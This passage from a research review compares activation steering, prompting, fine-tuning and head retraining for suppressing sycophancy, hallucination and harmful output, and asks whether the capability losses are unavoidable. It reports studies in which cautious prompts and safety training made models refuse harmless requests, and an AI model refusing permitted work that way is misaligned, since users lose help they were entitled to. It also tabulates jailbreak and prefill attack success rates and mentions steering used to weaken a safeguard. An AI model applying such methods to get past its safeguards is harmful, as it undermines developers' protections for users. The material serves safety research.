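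Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that their gate reduced toxicity more than AlphaSteer did and preserved more of the model's performance. They suggest AlphaSteer overfits when examples are scarce because its matrix has so many adjustable numbers. For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix has nearly 17 million numbers per layer, compared with 4,097 for the gate. AlphaSteer's designers built it to produce refusals, though, so reducing toxicity may not be the best test of it.

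Gated steering also gave a consistently better trade-off between toxicity and performance than ungated steering across the range of strengths tested. Both versions use the same intervention, so the improvement must come from deciding when to apply it and how strongly.

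## Do prompting and training achieve the same change at a lower cost?

Developers can make a model less sycophantic without changing its activations while it runs, either by prompting it or by training it further. If either method reduces sycophancy as much as suppression does and leaves the model's abilities intact, then reducing sycophancy doesn't require the loss of ability that suppression causes.

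Prompting and training support slightly different conclusions. A prompt leaves the weights alone, so if it produces the same behavior without the loss seen under suppression, this shows that the model could already behave this way and that the loss came from the intervention. Training produces a different model, so if only training avoids the loss, the original model may well have needed the suppressed component.

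### Asking for a style instead of steering toward it

*Mind the Performance Gap* compares prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples that do and don't fit it, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values. The researchers tested 14 styles on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5 for style and coherence.

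| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Steering lowered accuracy by 18 points in the small model and 12 in the large one, while prompting didn't lower it at all. However, prompting barely changed the style, raising the style score by 0.20 in the small model and 0.02 in the large one, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for steering. The paper concludes that prompting gives the best overall balance. Because the prompts had so little effect on style, the 70B result doesn't show that the model could have adopted these styles without losing accuracy.

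In the 8B model, combining the prompt with steering changed the style nearly twice as much as steering alone, yet accuracy was 6.6 points higher. Steering alone therefore reduced accuracy by at least 6.6 points more than its style change required.

The loss in accuracy also varied a lot between styles. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, while steering it to be concise left it at 60.8%. Explaining an exam question clearly doesn't conflict with answering it, so a clash between style and task can't explain the drop.

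The experimenters counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, so part of the loss comes from broken formatting rather than wrong answers. They also tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have done much less harm. All 14 targets were styles to add rather than failures to suppress. Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait damages coherence more than suppressing it, so these figures probably overstate the damage from suppressing a failure.

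### Twenty-three methods in two models

Yang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, running a set of tests called SteerScope on 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods include activation steering, two forms of prompting, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. Each method had to make the model bring up a given concept while it answered ordinary instructions, so this comparison, too, tests adding a behavior rather than suppressing a failure. A judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared on a scale from 0 to 2.

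They measured side effects in eleven ways: relevance to the instruction, fluency, MMLU, TruthfulQA, language understanding, maths, IFEval, two kinds of social bias, jailbreak success and false refusals. For each measure j they computed

d_j = (score before − score after) / (range of the scale)

and reversed the sign where a lower score is better. The combined score is the plain average of the eleven values, so 0.10 means that the model lost, on average, a tenth of each scale.

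An average like this can hide severe damage. If fluency fell from 2 to 0 and nothing else changed, the combined score would be only 1/11, or 0.09. Gains on some measures also offset losses on others. For example, a model that writes gibberish scores better on jailbreaks because it gives less help to the people attempting them.

In both models, no activation method had both a stronger effect than prompting and smaller combined side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. The result held in more than 99.8% of them when every weighting was equally likely. When they favoured weightings dominated by a few measures, it held in 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

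Although prompting was unbeaten, some methods had stronger effects, along with larger side effects. One of them, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The prompt was tested at only one strength, so we can't tell how large the side effects would have been for a more insistent prompt that matched those effects.

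Some of the simpler methods did worse than prompting on both counts. The table shows changes for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B on English instructions. All three scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
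| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering with a difference of averages, as CAA does, had a third of the better prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the losses from steering more than doubled, to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency, while its effect stayed about the same.

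Interventions learned through training generally did better than those computed from average activations or existing features. Yang and colleagues suggest that training gives feedback on the text the model writes, whereas averaging activations doesn't constrain that text. The wording of a prompt also matters, since the fixed sentence had a weaker effect than the longer prompt and reduced relevance more.

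The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model. Raj and others instead choose the layer that works best for each behaviour.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a reason why prompting does less damage. A prompt changes the model's activations by a different amount at each token, while most steering methods add the same vector at every token. They trained steering models, including A-PSR, to copy the changes that successful prompts make. These models compared well with prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark of concept steering, and on personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, because steering along a single direction couldn't reproduce the effect of complex instructions. The result fits the evidence that steering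 does less harm when it acts only on the tokens that need it.

### Prompts and training against harmful output

Results are more mixed when the aim is to suppress a failure. Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5, one of the few commercial models in this literature. The vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved the models' capabilities. But prompts worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the vectors no longer had an advantage, so the researchers ended the project.

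In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested ways to make Llama 2 7B resist attacks, and prompting did badly. They wrote two system prompts that told the model to be suspicious of requests. They also built a steering vector from pairs of harmful and harmless replies, and separately trained the model on the same pairs with LoRA. In the prefill attacks below, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it.

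| Version of Llama 2 7B | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steered, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Cautious prompt 1 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Cautious prompt 2 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| Safety training | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

The prompts prevented more jailbreaks than steering did, but they also made the model refuse so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score fell by a third or more. A better prompt might have avoided this, and newer models probably apply such instructions more selectively.

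Safety training beat the weaker steering setting on all three measures. Both methods used the same examples of harmful and harmless replies, so most of the loss from steering at that strength wasn't necessary to make the model safer. The MT-Bench result may slightly overstate the benefit of training, because half of the training data was ordinary conversations in which the model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench.

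Stickland and colleagues then tried to keep steering and remove its side effects by training the model to tolerate it. On ordinary requests x, they minimised

average over v of KL(steered model's predictions on x ‖ original model's predictions on x)

where v is a steering vector drawn at random from a collection built around concepts such as crime and anger. They left out the vector in some training batches so that the model would also keep working without it. In principle, such training could make steering useless. It didn't, which they attribute to the fact that jailbreak prompts look unlike the ordinary requests used in training.

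When steered at strength 0.75, the retrained model and the original had the same success rates for jailbreaks (17.6%) and prefill attacks (74%), but the retrained model scored 5.17 on MT-Bench and the original 4.67. Training thus removed about a quarter of the MT-Bench loss from steering. At strength 0.5, it removed about four fifths, with fewer successful jailbreaks and one more successful prefill attack out of 50. Part of the damage from steering therefore occurs because the model wasn't trained with altered activations, and developers can reduce it with training.

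Steering against sycophancy also worked better on the same retrained model. At the same steering strength, the retrained model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did and got more TruthfulQA questions right. Using a system prompt to tell the original model to ignore the user's suggestion worked less well than steering.

Training a model to be safer can also make it refuse more harmless requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to respond the same way with and without the misleading part of a prompt. Matching the model's outputs protected better against jailbreaks than matching its internal activations, but matching activations had almost no effect on how often it refused harmless requests.

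### Retraining the heads instead of removing them

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used pinpoint tuning, which trains only a few attention heads, on models that give in when a user asks "Are you sure?" They chose the heads by replacing each head's output with its output when the user agrees, and measuring how much less likely the model became to apologise. About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect.

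Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages in Llama 2 13B cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18% and raised accuracy after the user's objection from 30% to between 40% and 44%. Training the 64 strongest heads raised that accuracy to 47.6%. Other abilities weren't tested with the heads removed, so we can't compare how much removing the heads and training them harm those abilities.

They did compare training a few attention heads with training all the weights. Both versions learned from the same conversations, in which the assistant sticks to right answers and corrects wrong ones. HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code.

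| Model | What they trained | Right answers kept after doubt | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Nothing | 18.9% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| | All weights | 84.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| | 64 heads | 86.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Nothing | 63.6% | 42.6% | 29.3% |
| | All weights | 78.5% | 32.5% | 20.1% |
| | 32 heads | 84.7% | 43.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Nothing | 43.4% | 61.0% | 41.5% |
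| | All weights | 81.3% | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| | 64 heads | 86.5% | 59.7% | 45.1% |

In Llama and Mistral, training only the heads reduced sycophancy more than training all the weights, and it avoided the loss on GSM8K. The difference would not have shown up in MMLU scores. Training all of Llama's weights changed its MMLU score by 0.05 points, but the accuracy of its first answers in the sycophancy test fell from 49.0% to 34.3%.

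Finding the right heads seems to matter less than the method's name implies. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads in Llama, the model kept 74.1% of its right answers on average, and its first answers were as accurate as before. LoRA, which was applied without searching for heads, kept 79.7% and raised the GSM8K score to 37.9%. So most of the benefit is available without knowing which heads cause sycophancy.

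Full fine-tuning also did almost no damage in Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they fine-tuned Qwen 14B with a learning rate ten times lower than they used for Llama and Mistral, so too high a learning rate could explain much of the loss in those two models.

The trained models may have become less responsive to valid objections as well as less sycophantic. The reported accuracies imply that the original Llama corrected about 41% of its wrong first answers after the user objected, while the version with 64 trained heads corrected about 13%. Some of the original model's corrections were surely luck, because a model that abandons most of its answers will sometimes switch to the right one. The training was still worthwhile on this test, where users objected to right and wrong answers alike, but it would look worse if users mostly objected when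 the model was wrong.

Prompting could also work in one of these models, Qwen 14B. Including examples of good behaviour in the prompt raised the share of right answers it kept from 43.4% to 76.8%, with no loss of accuracy on first answers. Qwen apologised as readily as before but usually repeated the right answer anyway. The researchers report that the examples didn't help, which is true of Llama but contradicts their own figures for Qwen.

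### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering reverses the usual procedure by adding a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's residual stream during fine-tuning, then removing it when training ends. Because the vector already moves the model toward the trait, training should change the weights less in that direction.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in Qwen2.5 7B, using training data full of malicious replies. Training without the vector pushed the model's activations further along the "evil" direction, while training with it pushed them back. This reversal explains only part of the protection, because the method still worked, though less well, when the researchers deleted the part of the training signal that caused it.

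The best comparison with ordinary steering comes from Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Accuracy on these facts rose from 6% to 93%, but the model also became more willing to make things up. They then used each method at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level:

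- Subtracting the hallucination vector at run time lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also reduced MMLU accuracy substantially.
- Adding the vector during training left accuracy on the new facts at 79% and preserved MMLU accuracy.

Hallucination fell by the same amount, so at least 42 of the 56 points lost with run-time steering were avoidable. This result comes from one model, and steering every layer, as Chen and Arditi did, is a fairly harsh intervention. But the gap is large, and the new facts are the kind of knowledge that someone suppressing hallucination would want to keep.

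The remaining 14 points suggest that the vector can also interfere with learning. Grant and colleagues tested this by writing all the malicious training replies in capital letters. Without steering, the model learned both habits, scoring 91.9 out of 100 for evil and writing 99.4% of its text in capitals. Moderate preventative steering reduced the evil score to 37.5 and the share of text in capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice, but it also blocked the capitals. MMLU can't measure this failure to learn something harmless from the training data.

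Inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards, did about as well as the vector. It reduced the evil score to 31.5 with a similar loss of capitals (54.8% remained).

Adding a persona vector during training doesn't always interfere with learning. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), adding one while training on a harmless question-answering task raised accuracy from 40.7% to 48.9%. The paper suggests that the vector may have prevented overfitting, but the cause is unclear.

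*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the method affects safety. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data showing either hallucination or sycophancy and increased the vector's strength from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series and coherence didn't fall, but safety changed far more. The table shows the results for hallucination, with attack success measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

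| Model | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success had happened by strength 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96%. The training data had probably weakened the model's refusals, since Llama's attack success rate was 61% after training on hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophancy data. The vector may simply have prevented some of that damage, so the drop does not show that the model became safer than it was before fine-tuning.

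With sycophancy, the effects on safety were smaller and their direction varied between tests. In Llama, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench rate did not change overall, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

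Tang and colleagues also steered at run time, which brought both traits below 6% in every model, usually with coherence above 89%. They applied it to the original models, which had trait scores of 4–34%, whereas preventative steering had to counter fine-tuning that otherwise raised the scores to 89–100%. Run-time steering therefore had much less to remove, so the two methods can't be compared directly, even though it looks far more effective. They also didn't measure MMLU or safety for run-time steering, so we can't tell from their results which method has smaller side effects. A fair test would apply run-time steering to the fine-tuned models and compare the two methods at the same trait score, as Chen and Arditi did for hallucination.

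## How much of the cost is built into the model or the task?

Some of the loss from suppressing a component may be unavoidable. A task cost is a loss that any system would suffer, however it was trained, because the task rewards what the intervention removes. A model cost is a loss that every intervention on a particular trained model would cause, though a differently trained model might avoid it. The rest is a method cost, which a better intervention on the same model would remove.

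Let cost(i, M) be the loss when intervention i reduces a failure in model M by at least some amount e. Then

lowest cost for this model = min over i of cost(i, M)

lowest cost for this task = min over i and M of cost(i, M)

where M ranges over models of similar size and training data, since a larger model could make up the lost points in other ways. The loss measured with any one method is an upper limit on both.

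If one method suppresses a behavior with only a small loss, a large loss can be avoided. But a method that causes a large loss is only weak evidence that the loss is unavoidable, because all the methods tried so far may share a flaw. In Chen and Arditi's experiment on newly taught facts, steering during training lowered accuracy by 14 points, while equally effective run-time steering lowered it by 56. The task therefore can't require a loss of more than 14 points. However, the smaller loss came from a differently trained model, so the original model might still have required a larger one.

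Evidence that suppression causes little loss also applies only to the level of suppression tested. Capping the Assistant Axis roughly halved harmful responses with little measured loss, but removing the other half might cause far more. Such a result is also weak evidence about other cases, since Raj found that the usable range of steering depends on the behaviour, direction, layer, model and budget. The method that causes the least loss can even differ between capabilities. Yang and colleagues found that some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, though not overall.

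### Tests that reward guessing

The clearest cost built into the task comes from how tests score uncertainty. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason hallucination survives training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

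Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It can reliably answer 600 and guesses on the other 400, getting a quarter of its guesses right. An intervention then makes it abstain on 200 of those 400, chosen at random.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Abstains on 200 random guesses | 650 | 150 | 200 |
| Abstains on all 400 guesses | 600 | 0 | 400 |

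If the model abstains on 200 questions where it would otherwise have guessed, its errors halve and its accuracy falls by 5 points, although its stored knowledge is unchanged. A researcher who measured only accuracy would record the drop as lost capability.

A model that can tell good guesses from bad ones loses fewer right answers when it abstains. If it makes 400 guesses, half with a 40% chance of being right and half with a 10% chance, abstaining on the weaker half removes 180 errors and only 20 right answers. Any method that works by making the model abstain will still lose some right answers on average, unless the guesses it removes had no chance of being right.

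Whether abstaining counts as a loss depends on the grading. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and abstaining on the 200 random guesses raises the score from 400 to 500. With t = 0.25, the score is 600 whether the model guesses or abstains.

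This could explain some of the small drop in accuracy that Cavus and colleagues found after switching off hallucination neurons, because they scored refusals as wrong. It can't explain most of the large losses from steering, such as Phi-3 Mini's on GSM8K, which didn't involve refusals. An intervention can also avoid the trade-off by turning wrong answers into right ones. Suppressing single features did this in the models that Dimakopoulos and colleagues had fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts.

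Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any base model, meaning a model trained only to imitate text. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate measures how often the model's own probabilities fail to distinguish valid statements from false ones. It is high for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it no longer imitates the text. Reducing hallucination below this limit therefore makes the model imitate its training data less closely, which could raise its perplexity without making it less useful.

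Suppressing harmful output can also have a cost that is built into the task, because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives the example of advanced chemistry. If 100 people send the same question and one of them plans to hurt someone, refusing to answer blocks one harmful answer and 99 legitimate ones. Because the messages are identical, no change to the model's activations can tell these people apart, though information from outside the message might.

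### The argument from superposition

The argument that the cost is built into the model starts with superposition, which makes the directions of features overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest example, in which three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so changing one affects the others.

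For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the least possible total overlap:

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j. If a layer of Llama 3.1 8B held 65,536 features in its 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them would be at least 0.015. Moving the state by 1 along one feature's direction would then change each of the other 65,535 readings by about 0.015. These changes are tiny, but they would be nearly everywhere. If the features span the whole space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and every possible change disturbs something.

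The argument is stronger for related features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one are plausibly related in this way. If so, a model with more dimensions might still represent them together.

Overlap between directions doesn't have to lower performance, though, because later layers can filter out some of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A later layer reads each feature by projecting the state onto that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the projections are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the layer reads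 the correct values of 0, 1 and 0.

Now suppose that feature 1 is linked to a failure and we want to suppress it without disturbing feature 2.

| Intervention on feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 when only feature 2 is active |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Subtract its direction once | 1.5 |
| Project its direction out | 0.75 |
| Ceiling of 0 on its projection | 1 |

The directions are the same in every row, so the distortion here comes from the method. The ceiling can still cause distortion when features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, because it changes the reading of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.75. This is rare if the features are independent. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens are active together on one token in 10,000. The overlap could be common, however, if the model needs feature 2 in the same situations where the failure tends to occur.

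Young calculates how much safety can be improved without losing capability. Let v be the direction that improves safety fastest and c the direction that improves a capability fastest, both of length 1. If their cosine is −0.5, moving the state by 1 along v improves safety by 1 and lowers the capability by 0.5. Moving it the same distance along the part of v perpendicular to c improves safety by 0.87, which is 13% less, and leaves the capability unchanged.

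With many capabilities to protect, the share of the effect available for free is

√(1 − τ)

where τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. For k unrelated capabilities in m dimensions, τ is about k/m. Protecting 400 capabilities in a model with 4,096 dimensions would leave about 95% of the effect, and protecting 2,048 would leave 71%. A large unavoidable loss therefore requires either a capability that directly opposes the safety direction or so many capabilities that they fill most of the space.

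Young divides τ into a part that comes from the structure of the data and a part that comes from limited room in the model. The second part shrinks as models get wider if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. But τ squares the overlap between the safety and capability directions, so it is equally high whether safety and capability conflict or improve together. Young calls perfectly aligned directions an unavoidable trade-off, although in the paper's formula safety and capability then improve together. The analysis also assumes small, linear changes in a single layer and the same average shift for all inputs, and Young doesn't test it on a model. An intervention that acts differently on different inputs could do better than the limit Young derives.

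### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for a conflict inside real models in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained separate versions to prefer harmless answers or helpful ones. They ranked neurons by how much each kind of training changed their activations. The neurons ranked highest for harmlessness training were the "safety neurons". During text generation, they copied the activations of the top 20,000 safety neurons from the harmless version into the version trained only to follow instructions. This restored more than 90% of the safety performance, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

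About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. If each list held 20,000 of Llama's roughly 350,000 neurons, we would expect only about 1,100 to overlap by chance. The neurons linked to reasoning were largely different. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations between the harmless and helpful versions of the model. In the table, lower harm scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

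| Model | Activations copied | Change in harm score | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harmless into helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| | Helpful into harmless | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmless into helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| | Helpful into harmless | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Harmless into helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |
| | Helpful into harmless | +2.8 | +2.1 |

In all three models, the same neurons affected both safety and helpfulness, and each version's activations improved one at the expense of the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models less helpful because the two goals require different activations in those neurons.

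The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each version was trained for one goal, so the results compare two extremes and don't rule out a third pattern of activations that would serve both goals well. The training method could only rescale existing neurons, which may have forced the two goals to share neurons when ordinary fine-tuning would have given them separate ones. The researchers say they don't know how full fine-tuning would change the result.

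Helpfulness was also measured on BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. A refusal there can easily lower the helpfulness score even when it is the right response, so part of the apparent loss of helpfulness may come from the task rather than the model. Copying the safety neurons into the instruction-following versions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 0.1, which suggests that the copying did little general damage.

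### When partial suppression isn't enough

Suppressing a behaviour can cost more when several parts of a model can produce it, even if no single part is very important to other tasks. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed through sparse-autoencoder features can return while those features stay suppressed. A feature can therefore influence a behaviour without being the only way the model produces it.

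Suppose a model can produce a behaviour through any of five routes, and blocking each route lowers its exam score by 1 point. Blocking one route changes the behaviour almost not at all. Blocking all five eliminates it and lowers the score by about 5 points, or more if the skills the exam tests also rely on backup routes that run out. The losses from suppressing a few hallucination neurons may be small because other routes remain open.

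Even with this redundancy, a developer may not need to block all five routes. The routes might all depend on an earlier signal, and removing that signal would then be a smaller intervention. Cui and colleagues also brought the behaviour back deliberately, which shows that a model can still produce it but doesn't measure how often it returns in normal use. Blocking only some of the routes may be enough for a developer who wants fewer accidental failures.

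### How far the cheap cases generalise

One form of sycophancy seems to have an earlier signal of this kind, in the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in three models. But the sycophancy prompted by "Are you sure?" involves largely different heads, so the separation may not allow every kind of sycophancy to be suppressed with few side effects. Hallucination looks less promising, because steering Gemma 2 2B to decline unfamiliar questions also seemed to make it worse at retrieving facts it had learned.

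A more carefully chosen steering vector can avoid some side effects, as Li and Kasneci showed for weakened safeguards, but they had to search again for each vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, offer a more general method. Given an activation h, they look for a new activation x of the same length that has a fixed cosine with the target direction and minimises

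(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. A change counts for more if it lies along a direction that ordinary text uses heavily. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with plain vector addition.

That gain comes from the method by definition, because the model and the effect are the same. But the formula finds the smallest disturbance for one target direction, and a different direction might produce the same behaviour with less damage. Nguyen and colleagues measured success by how often attacks got through, so they were weakening a safeguard. It is still an open question whether the method helps as much when it suppresses a failure such as hallucination.

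Retraining can also reduce the side effects of suppression. Stickland and colleagues' method helped with both jailbreaks and sycophancy, but they tried it on only one model.

Other researchers change the safety training itself. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, remove the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that those tasks use, a projection of this kind turns the update g into

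g − UUᵀg

They report better safety than existing methods without losing accuracy in maths, code or instruction following. Young describes the same results less favourably, as losses below 1% on most benchmarks but larger in maths and coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar projection, but it protects general abilities only to a first approximation, so many small updates could still add up to a loss.

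These results are evidence against a large cost built into the task of safety training. They don't measure the cost of suppressing harm-linked components in the original models, and neither method was designed for hallucination or sycophancy.

### What a proof would need

A proof that a cost is unavoidable has to cover methods that nobody has tried. It would specify a class of interventions, a required effect e and a measure of capability, and then show that

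cost(i, M) ≥ c > 0 for every intervention i in the class with an effect of at least e

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove something close to this for added vectors. If P₀ is the probability of a right answer without steering and r is the steering strength, then with high probability

P(right answer) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)k(1 + br²))

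where k is between 0 and 1 and b depends on the model and the question. For weak steering, the loss implied by this limit grows with r², while the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to r. Halving the strength therefore halves the benefit but cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The proof assumes that steering shifts the answers to unrelated questions at random, and b reflects the size of those shifts. If an intervention doesn't change those answers, b is zero and the limit no longer implies a loss. The limit can also be too loose to guarantee a loss. With P₀ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, it starts at about 0.95, so weak steering might cause no loss. The theorems in *RealControlBench* (2026) are similarly restricted to small changes, and the paper does not claim that one family of interventions is always best.

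*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) covers a much wider class: every function that removes all information about a concept A from a representation X. If Z is what remains, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

When a concept A is perfectly erased from X, the information about X that survives can't exceed the information in X beyond A. Under the paper's assumptions, X determines A, so erasure must destroy at least as much information as A contains, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no concept. Losing even one bit can matter a great deal. If the bit records whether the user is right, a model without it can't treat right and wrong users differently. The theorem limits information rather than exam scores, and most interventions against failures don't need perfect erasure.

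Conditional interventions are harder to cover, because a perfect detector would leave every ordinary input alone. Let D be the total variation distance between the activations of ordinary inputs and those of inputs that lead to a failure. It is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector,

false alarm rate ≥ detection rate − D

If D is 0.9 and a developer wants to catch 95% of failures, the intervention must act on at least 5% of ordinary inputs. The gate that Ding and colleagues built opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of others, so D was at least about 0.96 for those harmful prompts. By this formula, catching 95% of them need not cause any false alarms. We could have concluded much less from a poor detector, because a better one might exist.

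The activations for all tokens usually preserve the whole text, so an unrestricted detector could do as well as one that reads the prompt directly. To prove this way that a cost is built into the model, researchers would have to restrict the detector, for instance to a linear classifier on the last token's activations. The proof would no longer apply once someone built a better detector. Researchers would also need a separate argument for the inputs on which the intervention is supposed to act, because even a perfect detector doesn't prevent damage there.
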